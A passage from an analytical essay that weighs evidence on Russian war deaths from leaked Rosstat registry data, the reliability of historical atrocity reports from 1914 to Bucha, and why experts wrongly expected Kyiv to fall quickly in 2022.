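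Most deaths appear several times, because the registry offices send a new version whenever they correct a detail or fill in a blank. The first batch has about two and a half versions of each record, so counting rows would have inflated the death toll by the same factor. Mediazona's data team kept only the latest active version of each record (*Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead*, 2026).

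About 286,000 deaths had no active record, because an official had revoked the last version. The team matched 23,000 of these to a replacement record and counted the other 263,000 as real deaths, since revocation usually means that an office entered the death too late for that period's statistics. The 263,000 make up 2.3% of the 11,658,178 deaths from all causes that the team had after merging the two batches. But offices often register soldiers' deaths late, so counting the revoked records may have affected the military count more than the total.

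### Were the records genuine?

The hackers' word alone would be weak evidence, because they had a side in the war and said they had put Ukrainian figures for Russian losses on Rosstat's website for about an hour. Rosstat's denial was also weak evidence. It admitted that attackers had hit its systems but said it had found no leak, which it would probably have said even if there had been one.

The journalists could test the records without trusting either party. They looked for the soldiers on the named list and found a matching record for 95.1% of those who had died by 29 September. Some of the names they used were still unpublished, so a forger could not have copied them from the website. Russian court rulings also include death registration numbers, and the leaked files contained 97% of those numbers.

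Some of the matches with the list were inevitable, though. Mediazona's *Four years of war* (2026) explains that its team had already confirmed many names using an earlier leak from the civil registry, obtained through an illicit background-check service called Manticore. Rosstat gets its death records from the same registry. For those soldiers, a match shows that the hackers' files are a real copy of the registry, but it doesn't independently confirm the deaths.

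A separate analysis, *Rosstat leaks* (Shukiurov, 2026), compared the number of deaths in the files with the totals Rosstat had published for 2023 and 2024, and found only minimal differences. The number of homicides also matched the official figures for 2021 to 2023. If the hackers had added a few hundred thousand invented soldiers, the total number of deaths would have been too high. They could have kept the totals right by relabelling ordinary deaths as war deaths, but then most of the supposed soldiers would have been elderly, and the inheritance register would not have shown so many extra cases for young men.

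Shukiurov's comparison of totals does not cover 2025 and 2026, when many of the deaths occurred. Meduza's *The deadliest year yet* (2025) reports that Rosstat stopped publishing overall mortality figures in the summer of 2025. For those months the evidence comes mainly from the names, the court rulings and the inheritance register.

The hackers also handed over records of nearly every death in Russia, whether from cancer, car crashes or war. This leaves less room for selection than a file of military losses would. Like the German factories that stamped serial numbers on tanks, the registry clerks were not trying to persuade outsiders. Analysts were much less trusting of a file of supposed Russian army losses that Ukrainian intelligence released in 2025. Meduza's *Counting bodies casting doubts* (2025) quotes Dmitry Treshchanin, an editor at Mediazona, who noticed "glaring omissions", such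 as figures on desertions. He also thought that Russian officers might have falsified the file before the leak.

### The count of registered deaths

To pick out the soldiers, the journalists looked at where and how each person had died and at any sign of military service, according to The Moscow Times' *New Analysis of Rosstat Leak Puts Russian Military Death Toll at 490K* (2026). They found 490,334 registered military deaths by 29 September 2026. About 425,000 of the records give a combat cause, and another 45,000 are for people whom courts had declared dead. The journalists identified the remaining 20,000 from indirect signs.

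The hackers had already published their own tally, which Hancock (2026) reported on 8 November in *Official Data Shows 450,000 Russians Killed in War, Death Rate Accelerating*. The tally relied heavily on Y36, the international medical code for deaths from "operations of war". Because that code also applies to civilians, the tally included residents of Russian towns that Ukraine had shelled. It was still lower than the journalists' count, partly because it used only the first batch of records.

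Meduza's *A leak from Russia's federal statistics agency* (2026) compares the counts of other outlets, which made their own choices about unclear records. The investigative site Proekt counted 474,000 war deaths. Another, iStories, was confident about 474,000 and reached 499,000 by including less certain cases. Novaya Gazeta Europe counted 490,000, the same as Meduza and Mediazona. The lowest and highest counts are only about 5% apart, so the choice of rules matters little. This agreement does not show that the records are accurate, because every outlet used the same files.

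### The modelled deaths

The register had recorded 490,334 military deaths by late September, but it did not yet include every soldier who had died. Meduza and Mediazona estimated the rest with a statistical model, putting the full toll at more than 700,000 by the end of September and about 720,000 in the autumn. About 230,000 of the 720,000, or nearly a third, come from the model.

Part of the gap is ordinary delay. According to Silent Crow's *Russia's combat losses in the data of Rosstat*, 26% of records arrive within one month, 39% within two, 69% within six and 99% within a year. If the register shows 6,900 deaths from a month half a year ago, an analyst can divide by 0.69 to estimate that 10,000 soldiers died that month.

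This correction gives too low a count if registration slows down. If only half of the records had arrived after six months, 6,900 records would mean 13,800 deaths. Registration did slow down, since 46% of the deaths from early 2024 reached the database within 30 days but only 21% of those from late 2025 did. The hackers therefore call their correction a lower bound.

The other part of the gap is soldiers listed as missing, and a curve based on registered deaths gives little information about them. A man whose body still lies between the lines has no death record, so he is not counted in the 99% or the remaining 1%. Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the share of late registrations has grown dramatically since 2024 and is still rising. The two outlets used notices that relatives had posted about missing soldiers, along with methods from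 actuarial science, which insurers use to estimate claims that nobody has filed yet.

The estimate depends on at least two assumptions. One is that the link between missing soldiers and later death records will stay roughly the same, even though Russia has simplified the procedure for declaring someone dead. The other is that most of the missing are dead, though some are surely prisoners or deserters. If one in ten of the 230,000 missing were alive, the total would fall to 697,000, and if half were, to 605,000.

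Mediazona checked the model's estimates for earlier periods against later records. YAC News reports errors below 5% for most of the war, but between 15% and 20% for the earliest and latest points. The model tends to undercount recent deaths because offices register some of them late, and Mediazona did not correct for this.

Other researchers reached lower totals from the same files. Novaya Gazeta Europe estimated 670,000 by projecting from the rate at which earlier records had arrived, but Meduza thinks it missed several changes in that rate. iStories estimated 611,000 but left out people declared dead by a court. Adding the more than 40,000 such deaths already in the register would raise its figure to over 650,000, so part of the gap between 611,000 and 720,000 comes from whether these deaths are counted.

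A cautious reader could put the true number between 600,000 and 750,000. It is very unlikely to be much below 490,000, because that would require a large error in the records or in how five research teams read them.

### How the earlier figures did

The Russian ministry's figure was far too low. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Researchers put Russian death toll in Ukraine at over 160,000* (2025) gives an estimate of about 20,000 deaths for all of 2022. If these were spread evenly from the invasion to December, about 13,500 had occurred by the time Shoigu announced 5,937, so he admitted to fewer than half. The estimate covers only Russian citizens, so it leaves out the many men from occupied parts of Ukraine who fought for Russia that year. Still, a reader would have been right to treat the ministry's figure as a minimum, since Russia had reason not to overstate its losses.

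The list of names was also meant as a minimum, and it was a reliable one. By December 2026, its compilers had found about 60% as many soldiers as the register listed and about 40% of the modelled total. Experts the BBC interviewed in January 2025 had guessed that the list covered 45% to 65% of the dead. That range fits registered deaths but is too high if most of the missing have died.

Compilers of international conflict statistics have the same problem and less evidence. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden, a standard source for researchers, counts deaths reported by news media and international organisations and has strict rules about what to include, so it probably undercounts. In *The underreported death toll of wars*, Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the undercount. They asked experts how far the true number was likely to be from a reported one, and used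 the answers to build a statistical model. For a given number of reported deaths and type of violence, the model produces a range of plausible true numbers with a probability for each.

Their answer rests on expert judgement, because most wars have no registry that anyone can hack. Russia has notaries, obituaries and social media, and hundreds of volunteers' hours went into the list, yet it still missed two in every five registered deaths. In a war without these advantages, a count from news reports could easily miss a larger share. Such counts tend to be too low because compilers leave out deaths that nobody reported, whereas an air force's claims about enemy losses tend to be too high.

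The estimates from the inheritance register were more accurate than the list. In July 2024 the method produced an estimate of 120,000 deaths, and The Moscow Times' *Report Estimates 120,000 Russian Soldiers Killed in Ukraine* (2024) gives a likely range of 106,000 to 140,000. Mediazona concluded from the leak that these estimates had been largely accurate but too low for missing soldiers. Mediazona had an interest in that conclusion, but other outlets have the same files and can repeat the comparison.

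Much of the increase from 352,000 deaths at the end of 2025 to 720,000 less than a year later must come from men who had died earlier and whom the previous estimate left out, including those reported missing after July 2025. If all 368,000 additional deaths had occurred in between, about 41,000 soldiers would have died each month for nine months. Shukiurov found just over 19,000 deaths in May 2025, the highest monthly figure in the records so far, although recent months are incomplete.

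The leak also makes the Western estimates look low. CSIS's 300,000 was already below Meduza's estimate for the same date, and the leak suggests Meduza's was too low. Britain's 250,000 is harder to judge because it included the missing, and the modelled total for June 2025 would depend heavily on how many men were missing by then.

### Was Ukraine's total inflated?

Many readers discounted the Ukrainian General Staff's total as propaganda, with good reason, because armies have a record of exaggerating enemy losses. Subtracting the estimated dead from that total gives the number of wounded it implies.

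| Deaths assumed | Wounded implied by 1,552,840 | Wounded per death |
|---|---|---|
| 490,334 (registered only) | 1,062,506 | 2.2 |
| 611,000 (iStories) | 941,840 | 1.5 |
| 720,000 (Meduza and Mediazona) | 832,840 | 1.2 |

A common rule of thumb for modern wars is about three wounded for each death. By that ratio, 720,000 deaths would mean nearly 2.9 million casualties, and the registered deaths alone would mean almost two million, so the Ukrainian total would be too low.

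The old rule may not fit this war. Drones often hunt wounded soldiers, and vehicles can seldom get close enough to the front to collect them, so a larger share of the wounded probably die. The Ukrainian intelligence file from 2025 listed 158,529 wounded and 120,710 dead or missing, or 1.3 wounded for each soldier dead or missing. This ratio is close to the last row of the table, but it is weak support because the file's authenticity is in doubt and the file came from the same government as the total.

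Ukrainian observers may also have missed many of the wounded. A drone operator can usually see that a man has stopped moving, but may never see a soldier who is hit by a fragment in a cellar and walks to the rear. Alternatively, the model may overstate deaths, in which case the true ratio would be closer to two.

None of these explanations implies that the total was greatly exaggerated. If the General Staff had overstated Russian casualties by half, the true total would be about 1,035,000, and 720,000 dead would leave only 315,000 wounded, fewer than one for every two deaths. Halving the total, as officers in the Second World War often did with claims, gives 776,420 casualties, which would leave about 56,000 wounded. Even if only the registered deaths are counted, the halved total would leave fewer than 0.6 wounded per death. The total was therefore probably not much inflated, and it may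 well have been too low. Reading it as a death toll, however, would have overstated the deaths by a factor of two or more.

As with the Pentagon's count for Vietnam, a roughly correct total does not mean each day's figure is correct. The Ukrainian total also covers everyone who fights for Russia, while the inheritance estimates cover only Russian citizens. Shukiurov found 6,947 foreign citizens among the dead in the leaked records, too few to change the ratio much.

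The toll of 720,000 dead can also be checked against the number of men Russia has sent to Ukraine. Novaya Gazeta Europe cites a cautious estimate that 1.5 to 1.6 million contract and mobilised soldiers had fought there by May 2026, not counting volunteers. Both Putin and Ukrainian officials put the force now in Ukraine at up to 700,000. Adding the dead brings the total to 1.42 million, which leaves at most 180,000 for all those discharged, captured or permanently disabled. That seems too few, so either more men served than the estimate counts, as volunteers and the summer's recruits would suggest, or the death toll is somewhat too high.

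The same arithmetic means that most of the roughly 830,000 wounded in the last row cannot have left the army for good. Many must have returned to the front, where some were wounded again or died. The General Staff would count a man wounded in March and killed in June as two casualties, so its total can be accurate and still exceed the number of people killed or wounded.

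## When was belief in atrocity reports the mistake, and when was disbelief?

Believing a false atrocity report may help to start a war, and disbelieving a true one may leave the victims without help. The first mistake can also lead to the second, because people who learn that propagandists fooled them tend to distrust the next report, whoever makes it.

### The Bryce Report

German troops entered Belgium in August 1914, and within weeks refugees were describing massacres. In December the British government asked a committee of lawyers and scholars to assess the evidence. Its chairman, Viscount Bryce, was a historian and former ambassador to the United States who had studied in Germany and admired its culture. The committee published its report in May 1915, and American newspapers printed long extracts.

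The Committee on Alleged German Outrages (1915) did not question any witnesses itself. It worked from more than 1,200 statements that lawyers had taken, mostly from Belgian refugees. The lawyers had no power to put witnesses under oath. The committee threw out every statement whose examiner had noted doubts about the witness. It also withheld the witnesses' names, because many had relatives in occupied Belgium.

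The committee's members wrote that they began with doubts and lost them when hundreds of people from different places, who had not communicated with one another, described the same things. This agreement is weaker evidence than the committee supposed, because many of the refugees had probably spent months hearing the same rumours. Diaries that British troops had taken from dead German soldiers were better evidence. One diarist described villagers who knelt and prayed before his comrades shot them, and he had no reason to invent a crime by his own army.

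Historians have since confirmed the main charge, that the German army deliberately killed civilians. It killed 5,521 in Belgium and 906 in France between August and October 1914, according to *Atrocities*, an article in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

The committee was much less reliable on details, understating some atrocities and overstating others. It recorded ten deaths in Aarschot, where German troops murdered 169 civilians, and its figures for Dinant add up to 410 deaths, when the true number was 674. Yet it printed 55 statements about Hofstade, where the Germans murdered fewer than ten people. The historian Jeff Lipkes later rated the printed statements from 1 (probably invented) to 5 (very likely true). For Aarschot, civilians' statements averaged 4.73 and Belgian soldiers' statements averaged 2.4. Soldiers supplied 85% of the statements about Hofstade.

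The most lurid stories have held up worst. *The Bryce Report (excerpts)* includes a story that German soldiers nailed a small child to a farmhouse door. The Bryce committee called this "almost incredible" but felt bound to accept it. By Hume's rule that less probable claims need more proof, it should have asked for much stronger evidence of this crime than of a shooting.

German soldiers also believed false atrocity stories, and thousands of civilians died as a result. They had been trained to expect civilian snipers, so when hidden French or Belgian troops fired at them from a distance, they blamed the villagers. At Dinant, French soldiers fired across the river Meuse at German troops who were guarding a group of local people. The captives could not have fired the shots, but the German commander ordered his men to kill them. 77 people died, most of them women and children.

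1914-1918-online concludes that Belgian civilians did virtually no shooting. The German government defended the executions in a White Book, an official collection of documents that included stories of Belgians gouging out the eyes of wounded soldiers. Most of the statements in it were sworn, so an oath would not necessarily have made Bryce's witnesses more accurate.

### How readers learned to distrust such reports

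In April 1917 *The Times* and the *Daily Mail* reported that the Germans were boiling down their own dead soldiers for fat. *The German Corpse Factory* (Neander, 2013) traces the story to rumours in Belgium and the Allied trenches. Propagandists combined these with a deliberately mistranslated passage in which a German journalist had mentioned a plant that processed animal carcasses. In October 1925 John Charteris, the British army's former intelligence chief in France, told an audience in New York that he had invented the story, but denied it when he got home. That December the foreign secretary disowned the story in Parliament.

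Three years later Arthur Ponsonby, a Labour MP who had opposed the war, published *Falsehood in War-time* (1928), a collection of wartime lies from several countries. He had plenty of real examples. But according to Adam Matthew Digital's *The British Propaganda Effort 1914-1919*, he blamed deliberate propaganda for almost every tall story he could find. Neander cites the historian Adrian Gregory, who argued that most atrocity stories began as rumours among the public before they reached the newspapers.

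Ponsonby's book is also selective, because he went looking for false stories. He could have filled it with them whether one atrocity report in ten was false or nine in ten. Some readers still concluded that most of the reports were false. *The Great Lie*, a 1930 review from the World Socialist Movement, describes wartime propaganda as "lies by the cubic ton".

The Bryce committee had promised that its original witness statements would be available after the war, but in 1939 officials told a historian that they were lost. According to Lipkes, officials found them in 1942, and a German rocket probably destroyed them later. History News Network reports that the missing files led most historians to dismiss nearly all the atrocities in the Bryce report as fabrications. By then, many educated people in Britain and America had learned that lurid details were often false. They wrongly believed that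 the German army had committed few crimes in Belgium, where it had carried out mass killings.

### The murder of Europe's Jews

In August 1942 Gerhart Riegner, the World Jewish Congress representative in Geneva, sent a warning to London and Washington. The version in Riegner (1942), *Riegner Telegram*, describes a plan at Hitler's headquarters to deport 3.5 to 4 million Jews to the East and exterminate them "at one blow" in the autumn, perhaps with prussic acid. Riegner could not confirm the plan, but he described his informant as generally reliable and close to the highest German authorities. An officer using the Admiralty code might have graded the warning B3.

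The warning was wrong mainly in understating the killing. German units had been shooting Jews in the occupied Soviet Union since the summer of 1941, and by August 1942 the Germans were gassing Jews in camps in Poland.

Leland Harrison, the American envoy in Switzerland, thought the message had the "earmarks of war rumor inspired by fear", according to DocsTeach's *Telegram to Secretary of State from American Legation at Bern, Switzerland*. He believed that Jews were dying of maltreatment, hunger and disease. The State Department drafted a letter about Riegner's warning to its intended recipient, the American Jewish leader Rabbi Stephen Wise. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum reports that a supervisor crossed out the text and wrote "Do not send". Wise received the message by way of Britain at the end of August. The State Department did not tell him that the reports were true until November,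 after four sworn statements had reached Washington.

Another telegram reached the Polish embassy in Washington in September, reporting that the Germans had murdered about 100,000 Jews from the Warsaw ghetto and were making soap and fertiliser from the corpses. Holocaust historians reject the story of soap factories, and at the time it reminded officials of the corpse factory story of 1917. Neander quotes Paul Squire, the American consul in Geneva, who complained that such reports contained leftovers from the last war's horror tales. A year later the chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee compared the reports from Poland to the corpse factory story, which he called "a grotesque lie".

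Officials were right to doubt the rumour that the Germans were making soap from corpses, but that rumour was a poor reason to doubt the reports of mass killing. Terrified people would probably spread false rumours during a real massacre too, as Belgian refugees did in 1914.

### How far did the earlier hoax explain the disbelief?

Neander thinks the memory of the corpse factory hoax undermined the reports from Poland and delayed action that might have saved many lives. The strongest evidence is that officials mentioned the hoax in private papers, where they had less need of an excuse. But the memory did not always lead to disbelief. After reading the September telegram, Lord Halifax, the British ambassador in Washington, wrote in his diary that the story was "a good deal more likely to be true" than in the last war.

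*The Vagaries of British Compassion* (Wallis, 2010) compares British reactions to a series of foreign atrocities. In the 1930s, after the government had disowned the First World War story of a German corpse factory, Britons protested against atrocities in Abyssinia, Spain and China. If the hoax had made them distrust all such reports, they would probably have doubted these too. Wallis argues that the British understood what was happening to the Jews but felt less compassion for them than for other victims. If Wallis is right, some of the apparent disbelief was indifference.

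The comparison is not quite fair, because reporters and cameramen worked in Spain and China but could not visit the camps in Poland. The murder of a whole people was also much less likely in advance than the bombing of a town.

In 1943 Jan Karski, a courier for the Polish underground who had seen the Warsaw ghetto, told Felix Frankfurter what was happening to Poland's Jews. Frankfurter, a US Supreme Court justice and adviser to President Roosevelt, answered that he could not believe it. He was himself Jewish, and indifference can hardly explain his reaction. When the Polish ambassador protested, Frankfurter replied, "I am not saying that he is lying," according to Facing History & Ourselves' *The Difference between Knowing and Believing*.

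This position is hard to defend. If Karski was honest and could not have been mistaken about what he had seen, his account was true. PBS's *Against Mind and Heart* (2023) attributes Frankfurter's reaction to a human inability to believe facts too awful to bear. The quoted words come from Karski, who told the story many years later, and they don't mention the First World War.

An eyewitness persuaded Willem Visser 't Hooft, a Dutch theologian who had dismissed similar reports as propaganda. The corpse factory story probably gave doubtful officials a respectable reason to wait, and may have delayed them by weeks or months. Even without that story, many people would have struggled to believe in a crime with so little precedent, and many governments would have given it a low priority.

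### Kuwait in 1990 and Bucha in 2022

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. That October a 15-year-old girl, who gave only her first name, Nayirah, told a group of US congressmen that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of hospital incubators and leave them to die on the floor. The organisers said they were withholding her surname to protect her family in Kuwait. President Bush and several senators repeated the story before the Senate voted 52 to 47 to authorise war. Three senators switching sides would have reversed the result, but nobody can show that the story changed any votes.

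In January 1992 the journalist John MacArthur revealed in *The New York Times* that Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States. A public relations firm had helped prepare her testimony on behalf of a campaign group funded by the Kuwaiti government. Amnesty International had supported the story in December 1990, reporting 312 dead babies, but withdrew the claim after its researchers visited Kuwait and found no reliable evidence. Nayirah later told investigators hired by Kuwait that she had seen one baby outside an incubator, and only for a moment.

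Like the Belgian refugees, Nayirah had a plausible reason to hide her name, but hiding it also kept listeners from learning how much her family stood to gain. Here too, a false story grew up around real crimes, since Iraqi troops did torture and kill hundreds of Kuwaitis.

Russian troops left Bucha, a town near Kyiv, at the end of March 2022, and within days journalists photographed bodies lying in Yablunska Street. Russia's defence ministry said that no resident had suffered any violence while its troops were there, and that Ukraine had staged the scene after they left. The denial alone was very weak evidence, since Russia would have issued it whether or not it was true.

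But the ministry had also made a claim about dates that others could test. *The New York Times* found dark shapes in the same positions as the bodies in satellite images from mid-March, about three weeks before the bodies were photographed. A drone video from the same street showed Russian armoured vehicles firing at a cyclist, and later footage showed a body beside a bicycle at that spot. Ukrainian officials recovered more than 400 bodies in the town. By December UN investigators had documented 73 unlawful killings there and were still checking 105 more. The UN figure is lower because it includes only deaths the investigators had confirmed and judged unlawful.

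Anyone who remembered Nayirah and assumed that Ukraine had invented Bucha would have been wrong.

### Acting on a report that is probably false

A person can act on a report without believing it. Suppose an official receives a report that a militia is about to kill the 100 people in a village, and thinks it is 30% likely to be true. Evacuating the village would kill about five old or sick people on the journey. Bombing the militia's barracks would kill 60 people, some of them civilians. For simplicity, assume that either action would stop the massacre.

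| Action | Deaths if the report is true | Deaths if it is false | Expected deaths at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Evacuate the village | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bomb the barracks | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The official should evacuate the village even though the report is probably false, but should not bomb the barracks. If the probability that the report is true is *p*, doing nothing leads to an average of 100 × *p* deaths. Evacuation therefore saves lives on average when *p* is above 5%, and bombing does so when *p* is above 60%. If the journey were twice as deadly, the threshold for evacuation would rise to 10%.

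By this reasoning, the State Department made a mistake in August 1942 even if its officials were right to doubt Riegner's message. Even a small chance that the message was true justified forwarding it to Wise, because doing so had almost no downside. Admitting more refugees would have been a larger commitment, but still a far smaller one than a military operation.

Frankfurter may have acted more sensibly than he reasoned. *An Account of Karski's Conversation with President Roosevelt* (Karski, 1943) lists him among the people who encouraged the president to look at Karski's material. But that material also covered the underground and Polish politics, so Frankfurter may have had those subjects in mind.

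The main objection to low thresholds for acting on reports is that they reward people who invent atrocities. Suppose that, before any report, the chance of a massacre in a given village is 2%, and that villagers report a threat 90% of the time when it is real and 10% of the time when it is not. A report then raises the probability to about 16%, which is enough to justify an evacuation. If easy help encourages false reports until villagers report a threat 60% of the time when there is none, a report raises the probability to only 3%. The official should then not order an evacuation, and people in real danger are left where they are.

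How much evidence to require before acting on a report depends largely on who gains from the response. Evacuation, asylum and a visit by investigators help real victims and usually do little for a government that has made up a massacre, although an army might invent a threat to empty a village that it wants. A lying government is most likely to want weapons or military intervention, as Kuwait did in 1990, so these should require stronger evidence than the number of lives at stake in a single case would suggest.

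Punishing fabricators would also help, but they seldom face consequences for the damage they do. Charteris had retired by the time the corpse factory story embarrassed his government, and some of the harm fell on Jews in Poland 17 years later. Ukraine acted faster in May 2022, when its parliament dismissed the human rights commissioner, Lyudmyla Denisova. One complaint against her was that she had publicised graphic accounts of rape by Russian soldiers that she could not support with evidence. A member of parliament said this had harmed Ukraine.

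## Why did experts expect Kyiv to fall within days?

Satellite pictures could help date the killings in Bucha because the killings had already happened, but nobody can check a prediction about a war until the predicted events are due. In the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, many Western officials, analysts and journalists expected Kyiv to fall within days. Russian troops never reached the centre of the city, and by early April they had left the region around it.

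### Whether Russia would attack, and whether it would win

Western governments had to forecast both whether Russia would attack and how the fighting would go if it did. American intelligence agencies correctly predicted the attack. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, describe how US officials knew Russia's plans in detail by October 2021 and shared much of what they knew with allies and the public. The officials named 20 January and then 16 February as possible dates, and both passed without an invasion. Just under a week before the invasion, President Biden said he was convinced it would come within days.

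Other governments doubted that Russia would invade. French military intelligence thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had better options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service reportedly told the CIA's director that there would be no invasion, and he was in Ukraine when the invasion began. President Zelensky thought Putin was bluffing. Ukrainian commanders expected any attack to come mainly in the Donbas, in the east, partly because the land north of Kyiv is bad for tanks.

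The French correctly predicted that the war would be costly but didn't expect it to happen, while the Americans predicted the invasion but underestimated how hard it would be. These errors are probably connected. Someone who thinks an invasion would be ruinous will doubt that a sensible leader would order it, and someone who thinks it would be easy will take the preparations more seriously. In October 2021 US officials concluded that the Russians believed they could take Kyiv in 72 hours. That belief was good evidence that they would attack, but much weaker evidence that they would succeed, because success also depended on whether Putin was right about Ukraine.

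People still confuse forecasts of whether Russia would invade with forecasts of how the fighting would go. In *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (The National Interest, 2024), the political scientist Peter Rutland discusses a study of the failed forecasts as if it were about why analysts misread Putin's intentions, though it is mostly about what they expected to happen on the battlefield.

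### Seventy-two hours

The best-known forecast came from General Mark Milley, then the most senior officer in the American armed forces, who briefed members of Congress behind closed doors on 2 and 3 February 2022. According to several congressional sources cited in Fox News' *Gen. Milley says Kyiv could fall within 72 hours*, he said Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale invasion, with 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian soldiers killed. Mediaite's *Gen. Mark Milley Reportedly Warned Congress That a Russian Invasion Of Ukraine* credits the story to the Fox correspondent Jacqui Heinrich, who broke it on 5 February.

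The public knows Milley's forecast only from anonymous accounts of a secret briefing. Nobody outside the room can tell whether by "could" he meant one chance in ten or nine in ten. At a U.S. Senate hearing on 10 May (*Senate Hearing 117-960*), Senator Angus King recalled testimony that Kyiv "was going to fall in 3 or 4 days", and a few minutes later said that senators "were told, explicitly, Kyiv would fall in 3 days". He may have heard firmer wording from other officials, or he may have misremembered "could" as "would".

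Milley gave the same number that US officials had attributed to the Russians four months earlier. This may be a coincidence. If it is not, a US account of what the Russians expected had become a US forecast, and anyone who heard both would have counted one estimate twice.

Ukrainians heard similar warnings. Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council, remembered someone telling him that Russia would conquer the country in four to five days.

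Analysts and journalists made many such forecasts. *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), by the military historians Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien, collects examples from *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times*, *The Economist*, NBC News, the website Just Security and others. It was published by CSIS, the Washington research institute that later estimated Russia's losses. One of the boldest forecasts in the collection came from CSIS scholars, and The Bulwark's *How Did the Experts Get Ukraine So Wrong?* also quotes it.

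| Date | Where it appeared | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2021 | CSIS | Russian forces would "likely" overrun Kyiv "in a matter of hours" |
| 9 December 2021 | *The New York Times* | Russia could devastate Ukraine's army in the east within 30 to 40 minutes |
| 30 December 2021 | *Financial Times* | Russia's superiority would enable it to overrun Ukraine's army in weeks |
| 29 January 2022 | *The Economist* | Russia could drive to Kyiv "perhaps as easily" as the Americans reached Baghdad in 2003 |
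| 2–3 February 2022 | Milley's briefings | Kyiv could fall within 72 hours |
| 10 February 2022 | NBC News | Russia could cause such confusion that the war was "basically over in a day or so" |
| 15 February 2022 | Just Security | Ukraine was unlikely to be able to defend itself successfully |

Most of these forecasts contain "could", which makes them hard to refute, because Kyiv's survival does not prove that it could not have fallen in three days. Readers nevertheless took them as predictions, with good reason, since people do not usually put a number of hours on something they consider unlikely. The CSIS and Just Security forecasts gave some indication of probability, so it is fairer to count those two as mistakes.

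### What happened around Kyiv

On the first day, Russian airborne troops attacked Hostomel airport, less than 10 kilometres from Kyiv. If they had held it and kept the runway usable, Russia could have flown in more soldiers to advance quickly into the capital. Ukrainian national guardsmen, and then regular troops, held them back for a day. The Russians took the airport on the second day, but by then the fighting had damaged it.

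The attack from the north surprised the Ukrainians, and Gustafson and colleagues report that the Russians there at first outnumbered them by 12 to 1. But the Russians had brought supplies for only about four days. They had orders to limit shelling and bombing to spare buildings, and some had packed dress uniforms for a parade. The Russians did not destroy Ukraine's air force or air defences. Much of the ground was flooded forest that had not frozen, which kept their columns on the roads, where small groups of Ukrainian infantry could ambush them.

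The 72 hours ended on 27 February. On 10 March, two weeks into the war, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators that Russia still did not control Ukraine's airspace, according to the CIA's *ATA SSCI Transcript 10 March 2022* (2022). Russian troops withdrew from around Kyiv at the end of the month. In early April Milley testified to Congress again, and Fox News reported that he now thought the war could last years.

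### Why the experts agreed

Cohen and O'Brien's database contains 181 publications, which came from 26 think tanks and 19 newspapers and magazines, according to The National Interest. Cohen and O'Brien sorted the publications by the views they contained on Russia's forces, Ukraine's forces and how a war between them would go. They also held three workshops with intelligence analysts, historians and former officials.

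They found that nearly everyone agreed, but that the agreement came from few people. Their full text, republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), puts the number of analysts who dominated the subject at 10 to 20. These analysts cited one another, governments and intelligence agencies regularly asked them for briefings, and journalists kept going back to them. A reader who met the same forecast in a magazine, a think-tank report and a senator's remarks might have taken the repetition for confirmation, but all three could have relied on the same handful of people.

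Nearly all of these analysts were specialists on the Russian military. Major think tanks published fewer than five reports on a possible war from Ukraine's side, all in the weeks or months before the invasion. Yet Ukraine had been fighting Russia and its proxies in the Donbas for eight years, and the front there had barely moved since 2015. By 2019 Ukraine had doubled the number of its artillery battalions.

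The analysts also relied on evidence that would have looked much the same whether the Russian army was strong or weak. Its large 2021 exercise, Zapad, went smoothly but followed a script with few obstacles. Russia's air force had flown thousands of missions in Syria, but mostly against people who could not shoot back at aircraft. *The Economist* reported in 2020 that Russian prosecutors had charged 2,800 military officials with corruption in the previous year, and presented this as part of a recovery, but an army where theft was still rife might also have produced that many cases. Analysts otherwise wrote little about corruption in Russia's forces, though they wrote a good deal about corruption in Ukraine.

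The experts also compared troop and equipment numbers, often using the *Military Balance*, an annual list of every country's forces. Russia had about 900,000 soldiers on active duty to Ukraine's 209,000, and 1,857 combat aircraft to Ukraine's 160. By a common rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times as many troops as the defender, and Russia had more than four times as many. But in his foreword to the study, reprinted by the American policy institute NIPP, the historian Hew Strachan points out that Russia had only about 175,000 troops at the border. That was fewer than Ukraine had on active duty, and they had to cover a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres.

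Better counting alone would not have corrected the forecasts, though. Strachan writes that Russia never achieved a local advantage of three to one, but Gustafson and colleagues put its advantage north of Kyiv at twelve to one. If Gustafson and colleagues are right, knowing the exact numbers there would have made forecasters even more confident that the city would fall.

Many analysts also had the American invasion of Iraq in mind. They expected a devastating air attack, then a fast drive to the capital, then perhaps years of guerrilla war. Two days before Russia invaded, *Foreign Affairs* published an article titled "Russia's Shock and Awe", after an American phrase closely associated with the 2003 invasion. Strachan calls this mirror-imaging, because the analysts imagined Russia as a version of the United States. The comparison would have been useful only if Russia could supply and coordinate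 its forces as the Americans had, and if Ukrainians were as unwilling to fight for their government as many Iraqis had been to fight for Saddam Hussein.

Cohen and O'Brien studied only failed forecasts, including the three older cases in their appendix. They found a small circle of experts who agreed strongly and used confident language, but some successful forecasts may come from such groups too. Intelligence officers who disagreed with much of Europe correctly warned that Russia would invade. Without successful forecasts for comparison, Cohen and O'Brien cannot show how often a like-minded circle gets things wrong, but they do show that this circle's agreement deserved less weight than it received.

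### Judging whether people will fight

At the hearing in May 2022, Senator King told the intelligence chiefs that within 12 months they had overestimated the will to fight in Afghanistan and underestimated it in Ukraine. He recalled testimony that the Afghan government would last six months or a year after American troops left, but it fell two weeks before the withdrawal was complete.

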